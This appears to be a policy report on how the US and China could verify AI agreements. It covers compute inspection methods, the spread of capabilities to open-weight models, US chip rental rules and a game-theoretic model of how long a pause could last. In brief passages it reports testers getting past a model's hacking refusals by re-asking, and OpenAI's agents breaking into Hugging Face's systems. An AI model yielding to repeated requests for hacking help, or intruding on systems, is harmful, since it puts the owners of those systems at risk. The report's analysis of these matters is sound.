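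A developer that fears theft will encrypt the traffic between its chips, which also prevents inspectors from reading what their taps record. For this reason, Cankaya describes the strictest standard for protecting AI models from theft as a possible obstacle in the workshop report *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. The workshop participants discussed ways around it.

### Running part of the work again

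The traffic records become more useful if somebody can repeat the calculations behind them. Developers regularly save a model's weights during training. Inspectors could start from one save, repeat the training on the same data, and check whether the result matches the next save.

Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the training run. Suppose the saves divide it into 1,000 stretches and the developer has faked 50 of them. Inspectors who repeat 60 stretches at random have about a 95% chance of catching at least one fake. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the repetition takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 17 days on 1,000 chips. Repeating an honest stretch also gives slightly different results, because the chips' calculations are not perfectly repeatable, so inspectors would have to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

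A clever developer could falsify less by joining the beginning of one genuine run to the end of another, so that only the stretch containing the join was false. Inspectors who repeated 60 of the 1,000 stretches would have a 6% chance of testing the false one, so they would also need quick tests on every stretch. They could check, for example, that the weights never jump abruptly, or that each saved model shows signs of having memorized the text it has just trained on.

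A developer might also choose the starting weights or the order of the data to make a false training history look right. The agreement could require both to come from random numbers that the developer doesn't control. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model produces new training data as it goes, because nobody can shuffle data that doesn't exist yet. Developers increasingly rely on this kind of training. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the model generated the data, but offer no tested solution.

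Repeating parts of a training run, when that works, can establish almost everything an agreement might cover, including how large the run was, what data it used and how the finished model performs in tests. But it requires the model's code, data and weights, which no developer would give a rival's inspectors.

### What would a neutral facility have to keep secret?

The two states could repeat the computation in a small, specially guarded data centre, which Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The inspecting state would supply and operate the computers in an inner room, so that it could trust the results. The inspected state would control the outer room, bring in its data, block radio signals with metal shielding and search people on their way out. Only an agreed answer could leave, such as "the run matches the declaration".

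The inspectors would learn very little from yes-or-no answers. A thousand of them contain at most 1,000 bits of information, whereas an 800-gigabyte model contains 6.4 trillion. At one bit a second, copying the model would take about 200,000 years. Some answers would still be sensitive, such as whether a model can break into a particular kind of military computer, so the two states would have to agree on the questions in advance.

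Both states would also have to trust the computers. The inspected state would fear a hidden channel that leaked its secrets, while the inspecting state would fear a concealed flaw in a chip that made forbidden work appear legal. China could suspect a chip designed by Nvidia, and the United States could suspect one designed by Huawei. To reassure each other, they could take a random sample of chips, strip them down layer by layer and compare microscope images with the official design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the designer would have to disclose valuable plans for the comparison.

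*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper published by MIRI in June, describes a system meant to avoid the need for chips that both sides trust. Each state repeats the calculation on computers it trusts, and the states compare the results under controlled conditions. To deceive the system, someone would have to rig both sets of computers to give the same wrong answer. If the answers differ, the states know that something is wrong but not necessarily who is responsible.

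In this design, the inspecting state's computers still have to handle the other side's secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the published text of the same paper, lists disconnecting the machines from outside networks and wiping their memory among the extra defences. Another practical problem arises if the two states use different kinds of chips. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating one AI chip in software on another can be about 10,000 times slower, so the developer might have to rewrite its program for its rival's hardware.

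Friendlier parties have already tried part of this. An article in Lawfare describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which all parties could inspect the testing code before it ran. Unlike a human inspector, the code could not retain or pass on information unnecessary for the test. The trial showed that developers and governments can organise a confidential test, but not that the equipment would survive an attack by a state intelligence service.

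### Chips that certify their own work

Security features inside the chips would give inspectors the fullest view of how the chips are used. With secure boot, a chip starts only if its basic software is an approved version. That software could record every job and sign a certificate listing the code and data the chip had used. A related feature, Confidential Computing, encrypts the data so that the machine's owner can't read it, and runs only a program that all parties have approved. Inspectors could then test a model without seeing its weights.

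Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough. Intel counted 55 weaknesses discovered in 2024 in its own security features and those of its rival AMD, and individual researchers with small budgets have broken the protections of leading companies. Some hardware flaws cannot be fixed by a software update, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

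Manufacturers could also build chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence. This would help with hidden sites, because unlicensed chips would soon become useless wherever they were. But whoever issued the licences would have power over part of another country's economy. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce this danger, though it would also let a violator's ally block a shutdown.

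Governments might not have to wait for a new generation of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a small secure processor that sits next to an existing AI chip inside a sealed case. It could confirm the chip's location, record what the chip does or limit which other chips it communicates with. If someone opened the case, the device would destroy the chip. The small processor can be slow and simple, which makes it easier to secure than the AI chip. Someone would still have to install the cases on millions of chips, and each state would have to be sure the other had not built in a way to open them.

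### Who would have to keep the secret?

A large violation needs people as well as machines. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 to Llama 3 and Google listed 1,254 to the first Gemini models, and those lists probably leave out many builders, technicians and suppliers. If 300 people know about a secret training run and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 95%. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18%.

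Those figures are optimistic, because a government would choose loyal people and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues suggest sending all relevant employees regularly to an office the inspectors control, so that a visit would not mark anyone as an informer. The inspectors could show an employee part of the official declaration and ask whether it matches what they have seen. They could also offer money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023. But a Chinese or American engineer who reported a military secret to a rival would face much greater risks than someone who reported a bank, and might need asylum.

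Interviews can also expose a hidden project when nobody involved wants to inform, because the group has to keep its story consistent and inspectors can compare the answers. The parties could limit the questions to agreed subjects to protect trade secrets. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors for this purpose, because governments could abuse them.

Each side can spy without the other's permission, and spying can support all four checks. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. But those services have their own interests and can't always show their evidence to others. A smaller member of the agreement might have to take a great power's word that a violation occurred.

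Inspectors could also track leading experts. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people can contribute to advanced AI, chip design or chip production, few enough for a government to notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also says that verification benefits from the small number of people who can advance the field, but predicts that AI will automate much of the research. A secret project would then need fewer people, and whistleblowers and interviews would become less reliable.

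### How soon could a system work?

Scher and Thiergart assumed strong political support in the estimates of development times they published in November 2024. Most of the work since then has been small in scale.

| Method | Estimate in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register, site inspections | Under 1 year | Usable with access; no international system |
| Satellite images | Under 1 year | Usable for large sites |
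| Limits on connections between chips | Under 1 year | Experiments and a prototype |
| Compute accounting | Under 1 year, less certain | Needs better models of power and efficiency |
| Repeating part of the work | 1 to 5 years | Detailed designs; secure facility still missing |
| Location from reply times | 2 to 4 years | Proposed for near-term export checks |
| Secure processor in a sealed case, added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years | Needs development and mass production |

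Network taps at the edge of a data centre would fall around the middle of this list. Their designers consider the parts available and cheap, but *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the 2026 design, still invites readers to look for flaws on paper before anyone attacks a working version in the laboratory. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner than most of the technical methods, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

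Overall forecasts for verification are more hopeful than the state of the equipment suggests. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, finds that states could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they tried seriously. Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible even if states need it very soon, although most of the methods they review require years of research. Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to find ways around the technical layers until that research progresses substantially.

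These forecasts are compatible because they make different assumptions about access. States can manage without most of the new devices if inspectors may enter data centres, install cameras and read code. The devices are meant to provide similar assurance while revealing less. An agreement signed soon would therefore face a severe trade-off between transparency and security, and waiting would ease it only if someone paid for better equipment. Baker and colleagues listed $4.1 million in grants for secure processors in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), cheaper monitoring also helps an agreement to pause AI development last longer.

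Many proposals exist. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight plans for international agreements, one of which lists up to a hundred measures. But the field lacks evidence from adversarial tests, in which skilled attackers with a government's resources try to defeat a complete system. The system would also need regular revision. AMC Insights observes that the 1997 inspection procedures for chemical weapons still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

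With current methods, two cooperative states could keep a register, inspect declared sites and probably notice if tens of thousands of chips were missing, but they could not be confident of finding 1,000 hidden chips. Inspections would therefore give more reliable warning of a secret run of 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy 10,000 chips for most of a year, than of the 10^25 FLOP run in the example, which the same chips could finish in a month.

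## What happens when capabilities spread beyond the signatories?

Two states could inspect each other perfectly and still learn nothing about a laboratory in a third country or a criminal group with a downloaded model. How much this weakens their agreement depends on how and how quickly capabilities spread. In hacking, the best open-weight models are now roughly half a year behind the best closed ones.

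### How do capabilities spread?

Capabilities spread fastest when a developer publishes a model's weights, and nobody can reverse the release. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection afterwards. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro for its July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model refused some hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

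Only developers and the governments that regulate them can slow this route. According to MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026), China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed. The White House has a voluntary review of cyber risks, but it reportedly leaves out open models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

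A published method spreads more slowly than published weights, because whoever reads it still needs chips, data and skilled engineers. Companies can keep their methods secret, although employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs.

A competitor can distill a closed model even when the company publishes nothing, because it can pay for the model's answers. At $50 per million tokens, a billion tokens of answers cost $50,000, which is very little for an AI company. The provider can limit each customer's use, look for suspicious accounts and refuse the most dangerous questions. American companies also officially bar users in China, but MacCarthy reports that many Chinese researchers reach the models through proxies abroad.

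A thief needs to copy the weights only once, and could transfer the 800-gigabyte model from the earlier examples over a fast connection in under two hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, the transfer would take 74 days, which would give the developer more time to notice it. The limit would not stop an employee from copying the weights onto a disk and carrying it out. American officials have endorsed industry claims that Chinese developers stole models, but both the officials and the companies have a stake in those claims.

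Chips are harder to spread because nobody can copy them. American rules restrict sales of the most advanced ones to China, so smugglers go through other countries. One suspected case involves Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that the US government reportedly wanted to add to a list of restricted companies (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

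A company can also rent chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented capacity overseas makes up almost a quarter of China's computing power in 2026 and could approach a third in 2027. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* gives the think tank's 2026 estimate as 23%, while UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* gives it as 24%.

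Most of this capacity is in Southeast Asia. The investment bank Natixis links 32% of the data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to China, according to The Business Times's summary of its report. The share would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese. A register that recorded only chip owners would miss these tenants.

### How far behind are open models?

For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the last date when the best closed model was not clearly ahead of it on an index combining many tests. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model's estimated score must be higher than the closed model's.

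The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Six months may therefore be the more realistic figure. The true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and because companies don't always release their best closed models.

AISI tested only hacking skills. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The simulated network had no defenders. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

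Those results don't show that the lag will keep shrinking. Two closed models made unusually large gains in April 2026, and AISI says its findings can't predict whether open models will repeat them. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. These hacking results can't be applied to biology, where the lag could be shorter or longer.

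### What does an old capability cost?

Matching an older model gets cheaper over time, even as the best models get more expensive to train. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, close to the 150 of GPT-5 from the previous August. Epoch estimates that Kimi took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. An earlier Epoch study found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

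The cost of using a model is harder to compare. A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low price per task, because a weaker model may need more tokens or more attempts. AISI provides some figures, based on the prices that developers advertise:

| Comparison | Cost of 100 million tokens in the network attack | Cost per task that both models always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
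| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

DeepSeek's model was about 71 times cheaper per token but 45 times cheaper per task. For GLM-5.2, the saving per task was larger than the saving per token. Both comparisons leave out tasks that the cheaper model sometimes failed. If a model costs $0.28 per attempt but succeeds only once in 100 attempts, each success costs $28 on average, more than twice the price of the reliable model. The figures therefore show a large fall in the cost of easier tasks but are weaker evidence about difficult attacks.

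Some serious attacks are already cheap. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

### The adaptation buffer

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner bases her argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* on falling costs. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. Frontier models require huge numbers of chips, so governments can keep track of the few companies that train them. A fixed capability soon needs far less hardware, so a policy to contain it has to cover more and more people.

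Toner compares the spread of AI capabilities to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. At first, governments could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology has not developed this way. The Knight First Amendment Institute credits the need for enriched uranium with making nuclear non-proliferation at least partly enforceable, though enforcement also took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

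Toner wants governments to use what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread. Defenders then know what attackers will soon be able to do, and could repair the software that runs power grids, check orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue for reducing the harm from a given level of diffusion. They add that limits on diffusion also block useful applications and become less practical as the number of developers grows.

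Supporters of non-proliferation point to the damage a single attack could do. They argue that waiting for society to adapt is a gamble if some terrorists are willing to kill millions and present defences can't reliably stop them. Toner accepts this description of the danger, but not the supporters' conclusion that governments must track chips, protect weights from theft and build safeguards into models for as long as the danger lasts.

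The measured lags give them a good argument. If hospitals need 18 months to replace vulnerable equipment and attackers get the capability after six, the hospitals are exposed for a year. The Firefox exploits also show that attackers can learn from a repair before it reaches users. When a model runs on a criminal's own computer, no provider can see the misuse. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* raises this problem for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

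But indefinite control is hardest to achieve under these conditions, because the model is already on private computers. Wide access can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

Toner and supporters of non-proliferation disagree less in practice than it seems. She supports limited efforts to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, and says that many of them want a delay of only a year or two. She accepts that adaptation, her preferred approach, could fail if several dangers arrived at once or if a new technique suddenly improved already public models. Her argument concerns misuse by people, and she is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

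Delaying the spread of capabilities is probably worth more in biology than in hacking. Defenders can use a closed model to find and fix software flaws within weeks, but developing vaccines and building stockpiles takes much longer.

### How could two states buy time for everyone else?

The United States and China could lengthen the buffer because their companies make nearly all the leading models. In Epoch AI's data for early 2026, the strongest closed models were American and the strongest open ones were Chinese.

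Suppose an American company develops a closed model with a dangerous hacking capability, and a Chinese company is set to publish a model with the same capability six months later. If the two governments agree to delay that publication by a year, defenders with access to the closed model have 18 months to prepare instead of six.

The governments might instead delay the capability's first appearance by a year. If followers depend on copying the leader, the open model would then arrive in month 30 instead of month 18. Defenders would still have only six months with the closed model, but they would gain a year for work that doesn't require it, such as replacing old equipment. But if a developer in a third country could reach the capability independently in month 20, it would get there before the Americans and might publish the weights immediately, leaving no buffer.

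Slowing the frontier therefore helps most when other countries rely on the leaders' models and methods. Distillation suggests they do to some extent, but the measured lags can't show how quickly followers would progress if the leaders slowed down.

### Which agreements survive many holders?

| Agreement between two states | What happens when others have the technology |
|---|---|
| Human control of their own nuclear launches | Keeps its value |
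| No AI attacks on each other's infrastructure | Harder to tell who carried out an attack |
| Notice of serious AI incidents | Becomes more useful |
| Notice of large training runs | Still gives warning of frontier models, but misses cheaper copies |
| Joint limits on chip sales | Work while few companies can make the chips |
| Joint limits on publishing weights | Fail for a capability once anyone publishes it |
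| Ban on possessing a capability | Fails once the weights are public |

A promise to keep humans in charge of one's own nuclear weapons makes those weapons safer whatever models other countries have, but a promise not to attack the other side's power grid is less secure. If only the rival has the necessary AI, the victim knows who attacked. If ten groups, including the rival, have it and are equally likely to attack, the chance that the rival did it falls to 10%. The rival could use this uncertainty to hide a breach, or the victim could retaliate against an innocent state.

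The earlier example of an agreement, which requires notice of training runs above 10^25 FLOP, would not have covered several leading open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and two others each took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The agreement would still give warning of the largest runs, which are the most likely to produce new capabilities.

Sharing information about incidents becomes more useful as the technology spreads, because criminals could use the same open model against both the United States and China. The two governments have agreed in principle to explore such an arrangement, though its scope is unclear (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). American and Chinese experts in a dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua University have also examined whether the two countries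 could cooperate against misuse by non-state groups.

An agreement among suppliers needs every important supplier to take part. Suppose each developer outside the agreement has a 10% chance of publishing a dangerous model in a given year. With three such developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 27%, and with ten it is 65%. Chip sales are easier to restrict because so few companies make advanced chips. Toner considers export controls useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of them.

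A ban on possession would work least well once the weights are public. Each government could keep a copy on a disk that no inspector would find, and it would have good reason to, so that it could study the model criminals were using against it.

### The American rule on rented chips

In mid-November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing export restrictions.

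The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, 750 chips would take more than a year to perform 10^25 operations, so the rule also covers sites too small for a quick frontier training run. The rule combines the computing power of data centres that share work, and it can apply to chips already abroad if their operator starts renting them to Chinese customers (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)).

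Data centres that already provide significant computing power to these companies have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier reports the shipments. The United States may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them (The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026)).

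The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had advised that its regulations didn't cover renting computing power. It had also supported a bill to give it that authority, but the bill has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule.

A US rule restricting remote access to advanced semiconductors took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and departing from what the two presidents had agreed, and it threatened countermeasures (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing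 China’s access to AI chips*). The Straits Times reports that China, in its account of the meeting, called for coordination on AI safety and did not mention the chip restrictions.

Supply controls can support an agreement by keeping the number of holders small. The November rule could also produce useful records, since exporters have to find out who ultimately owns a data centre's customers. The United States and the Soviet Union could work together on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 because both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. The November rule instead restricts China, one of the two countries whose consent an agreement would need most, and so gives China more reason to build its own chips and keep their location secret.

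The direct effect on China's computing power may be modest. If the rule removed all the rented capacity, which is 24% of the total, a job that would have taken 90 days using the full total would take 118 days. The effect could be larger if the rented chips are better than those in China, or smaller if companies find ways around the rule.

Whether China has reason to cooperate depends on what Washington wants from the controls. In an interview with Wiblin, Toner said that there was very little agreement about their goal. If the goal is to keep China behind, Beijing is right to see containment and gains nothing by cooperating. If the goal is to prevent unmonitored use, Washington could license data centres that serve Chinese companies in return for inspections, and China would gain computing power by accepting an agreement. The BIS announcement includes no such exchange.

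The Shenzhen meeting shows that the two governments can keep talking about AI safety despite the controls. It is weaker evidence that they could agree on a chip register, because China would have to declare the rented capacity that the United States is now trying to cut off.

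## How long can a pause agreement hold while computing power grows?

Suppose the United States and China settled their dispute over chips and agreed to stop training more capable models for a few years. Each would worry about a breakout, in which the other secretly or openly exceeds the agreement's limits to gain a lead before its rival can respond. The agreement would not stop chip production, so each year both countries would have more computing power available for a breakout.

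### Would cheating come to light in time?

The response window is the time a state has to answer a breakout before it loses its strategic position. Inspectors use up part of the window before they notice a violation, and governments use up more while they decide what to do. A state can answer in time only if

time to detect + time to respond < time the cheater needs

The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran wanted it to need at least a year to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, compared with two or three months before the agreement. To keep this breakout time long, the agreement limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. If inspectors took two months to notice that Iran had started and governments took three more to agree on a response, seven months would remain.

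American officials asked a similar question about START I. A 1989 government assessment cited by Gan separated three tasks: collecting information, judging the strategic significance of cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the Joint Staff, which advises the country's top military officer, repeatedly concluded that gaps in monitoring posed little military risk. A militarily useful violation would also have been hard to hide. *Verifying START*, an article in Arms Control Today, argued that the United States would surely detect the infrastructure needed to deploy even a few hundred illegal warheads on mobile missiles.

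When each side had thousands of warheads, a few hundred more would not have decided a war. A single secretly trained model might matter far more, and training it would take much less time and equipment than building a few hundred warheads.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen and five colleagues, describes how a long pause might work. The group calls its proposal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

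The two governments make their agreement in 2029. They let AI improve under a shared ceiling on capabilities, which they raise together. When AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, they pause until 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. Research is open to both sides.

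Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains how the two countries would control the chips. They would send all new chips to licensed customers and trace existing ones through sales records, then move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side may inspect. The plan's designers estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. They think a government using the other 1.5% for a secret military project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

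The 98.5% figure is optimistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, computing power equal to about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips had been smuggled into China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total. China might be willing to show inspectors many of those chips, but smuggling has already made sales records a less reliable way to find hidden chips.

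Plan A's supporters do not want an indefinite pause. Astral Codex Ten notes that the Iran agreement barely lasted two years and expects that an AI agreement would also collapse eventually. Meanwhile, a hidden project would keep advancing, and better chips and algorithms would one day let a university-sized cluster train a dangerous model.

### Why a six-month lead can last a year

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, 2026). Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines this objection in a model with a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader pauses, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than six months.

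If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the time it needs is

catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the progress the follower gets from the leader divided by the progress it makes on its own, at the moment the leader stops. If the follower gets 80% of its progress from the leader, u is 4 and the catch-up time is about twice the lead, or 12 months.

In the full model, research speeds up as AI improves and computing power grows. Gan assumes the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time, taking both from the AI Futures Project, then calculates that the follower must get 81% of its initial progress from the leader.

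### What would each country pay to keep the pause?

A leader that pauses alone eventually loses its lead, so Gan asks when both countries would prefer to pause together. He gives each country these payoffs, before the cost of monitoring:

| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **The country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **The country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

He calculates the payoffs by giving survival a value of 1 and strategic control a value of 4. The countries split the value of control equally unless one breaks out unanswered and gets all of it. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. He subtracts 0.8 for advancing and 0.2 for pausing. If both pause, each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. A country that breaks out unanswered gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2.

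This is a prisoner's dilemma, but in Gan's version the countries can pay for monitoring. Let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a breakout, and w the response window in months. The chance of discovery within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that learns of a breakout in time restarts its own programme, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheater then also gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay if

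3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

which simplifies to

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w = 0.383 / w

Halving the response window therefore doubles the monitoring that the agreement needs.

Both countries must also find monitoring worthwhile. Each gains 1.5 from mutual restraint compared with a race, and Gan assumes that monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, where m is the number of discoveries a month. They will therefore accept at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 discoveries a month. Monitoring at that rate deters cheating only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would reduce each country's payoff by more than it gains from restraint.

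### The window shrinks

At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so the agreement passes easily. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. In his model, research capacity grows more slowly than computing power, doubling only once a year. Neither country's AI improves while both comply, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up faster.

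| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Monitoring cost for each country | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so the countries would still prefer the pause at month 18 but not at month 24. The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. The leader is still as far ahead as on the first day but has much less time to respond to a breakout.

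The date depends heavily on what Gan assumes:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

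If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of almost 14 months, which they don't have even on the first day. If it costs half as much, they need only 3.45 months. The pause in Gan's example lasts 36 months, and a country that starts cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarts on schedule.

### Why would a 32% chance of discovery deter anyone?

At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors discover 32% of breakouts in time, and the other 68% succeed. A breakout therefore has an expected value of 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, which is what the country would get by complying. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to cancel the expected gain from cheating because a discovered breakout leaves the country 1.5 worse off than complying, while a successful one leaves it only 0.7 better off.

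This is a much weaker standard than the American test for nuclear treaties, which requires confidence that the government would detect a significant violation in time. A government worried that it has misjudged its rival might want breakouts to fail at least half the time. In Gan's example, meeting that standard would cost each country 1.56 even on the first day of the pause, slightly more than the 1.5 it gains. Limiting breakouts to a 10% success rate would cost about 5.2.

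Whether a modest chance of discovery can deter cheating has been controversial since the Cold War. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* criticised American officials for relaxing verification standards in the SALT era, partly on the assumption that the mere possibility of detection deterred violations. Gan's calculation shows when that assumption holds, but to use it, each government must know how much its rival values a breakout.

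### How much depends on the chosen numbers?

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says the values he puts on survival and control are not based on evidence. Small changes to the payoffs can reverse the result. For example, if an unanswered breakout were worth 4 instead of 3.2 and nothing else changed, the agreement would fail from the start.

How long a pause can hold depends partly on how dangerous a race would be. The race in Gan's simulation is far more dangerous than his payoffs suggest. The simulation uses the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which rises to 80% when both countries race. At that level, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter a breakout. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and eventually the pause can hold,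 but only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat to restart is credible from the beginning, but the countries gain so little from restraint that the pause can't hold beyond the first few days.

Gan also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In his simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes the paused leader. But the leader restarts at month 36 and still reaches the final stage first, at month 39.6, because the follower's research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed. A breakout is therefore worth 3.2 to the follower only if it can use its brief lead, for example to disable the leader's data centres. If the payoff depends on reaching the final stage first, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

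Other assumptions make the agreement look stronger. Gan assumes that the follower's own research proceeds as if it had only 1.7% of the leader's computing power. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. For that to be 1.7% of the American total, the United States would have needed almost 120 million. China might use its chips less productively, but its own research probably contributes more than Gan assumes. If that research supplied 39% of the follower's progress instead of 19%, the pause could hold only until month 8.

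The cost of monitoring covers money and equipment but not the danger that inspections expose military secrets. Suppose each country counts that danger as a loss of 0.5, however often inspectors visit. The countries would then pay only 1.0 for monitoring, the minimum window would rise to 10.3 months, and the pause would fail just before month six. Gan also leaves out false alarms and repeated renewals. If both governments could foresee the month the pause would fail, each might break out earlier, as in a repeated game with a known last round.

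### Which chips would a cheater use?

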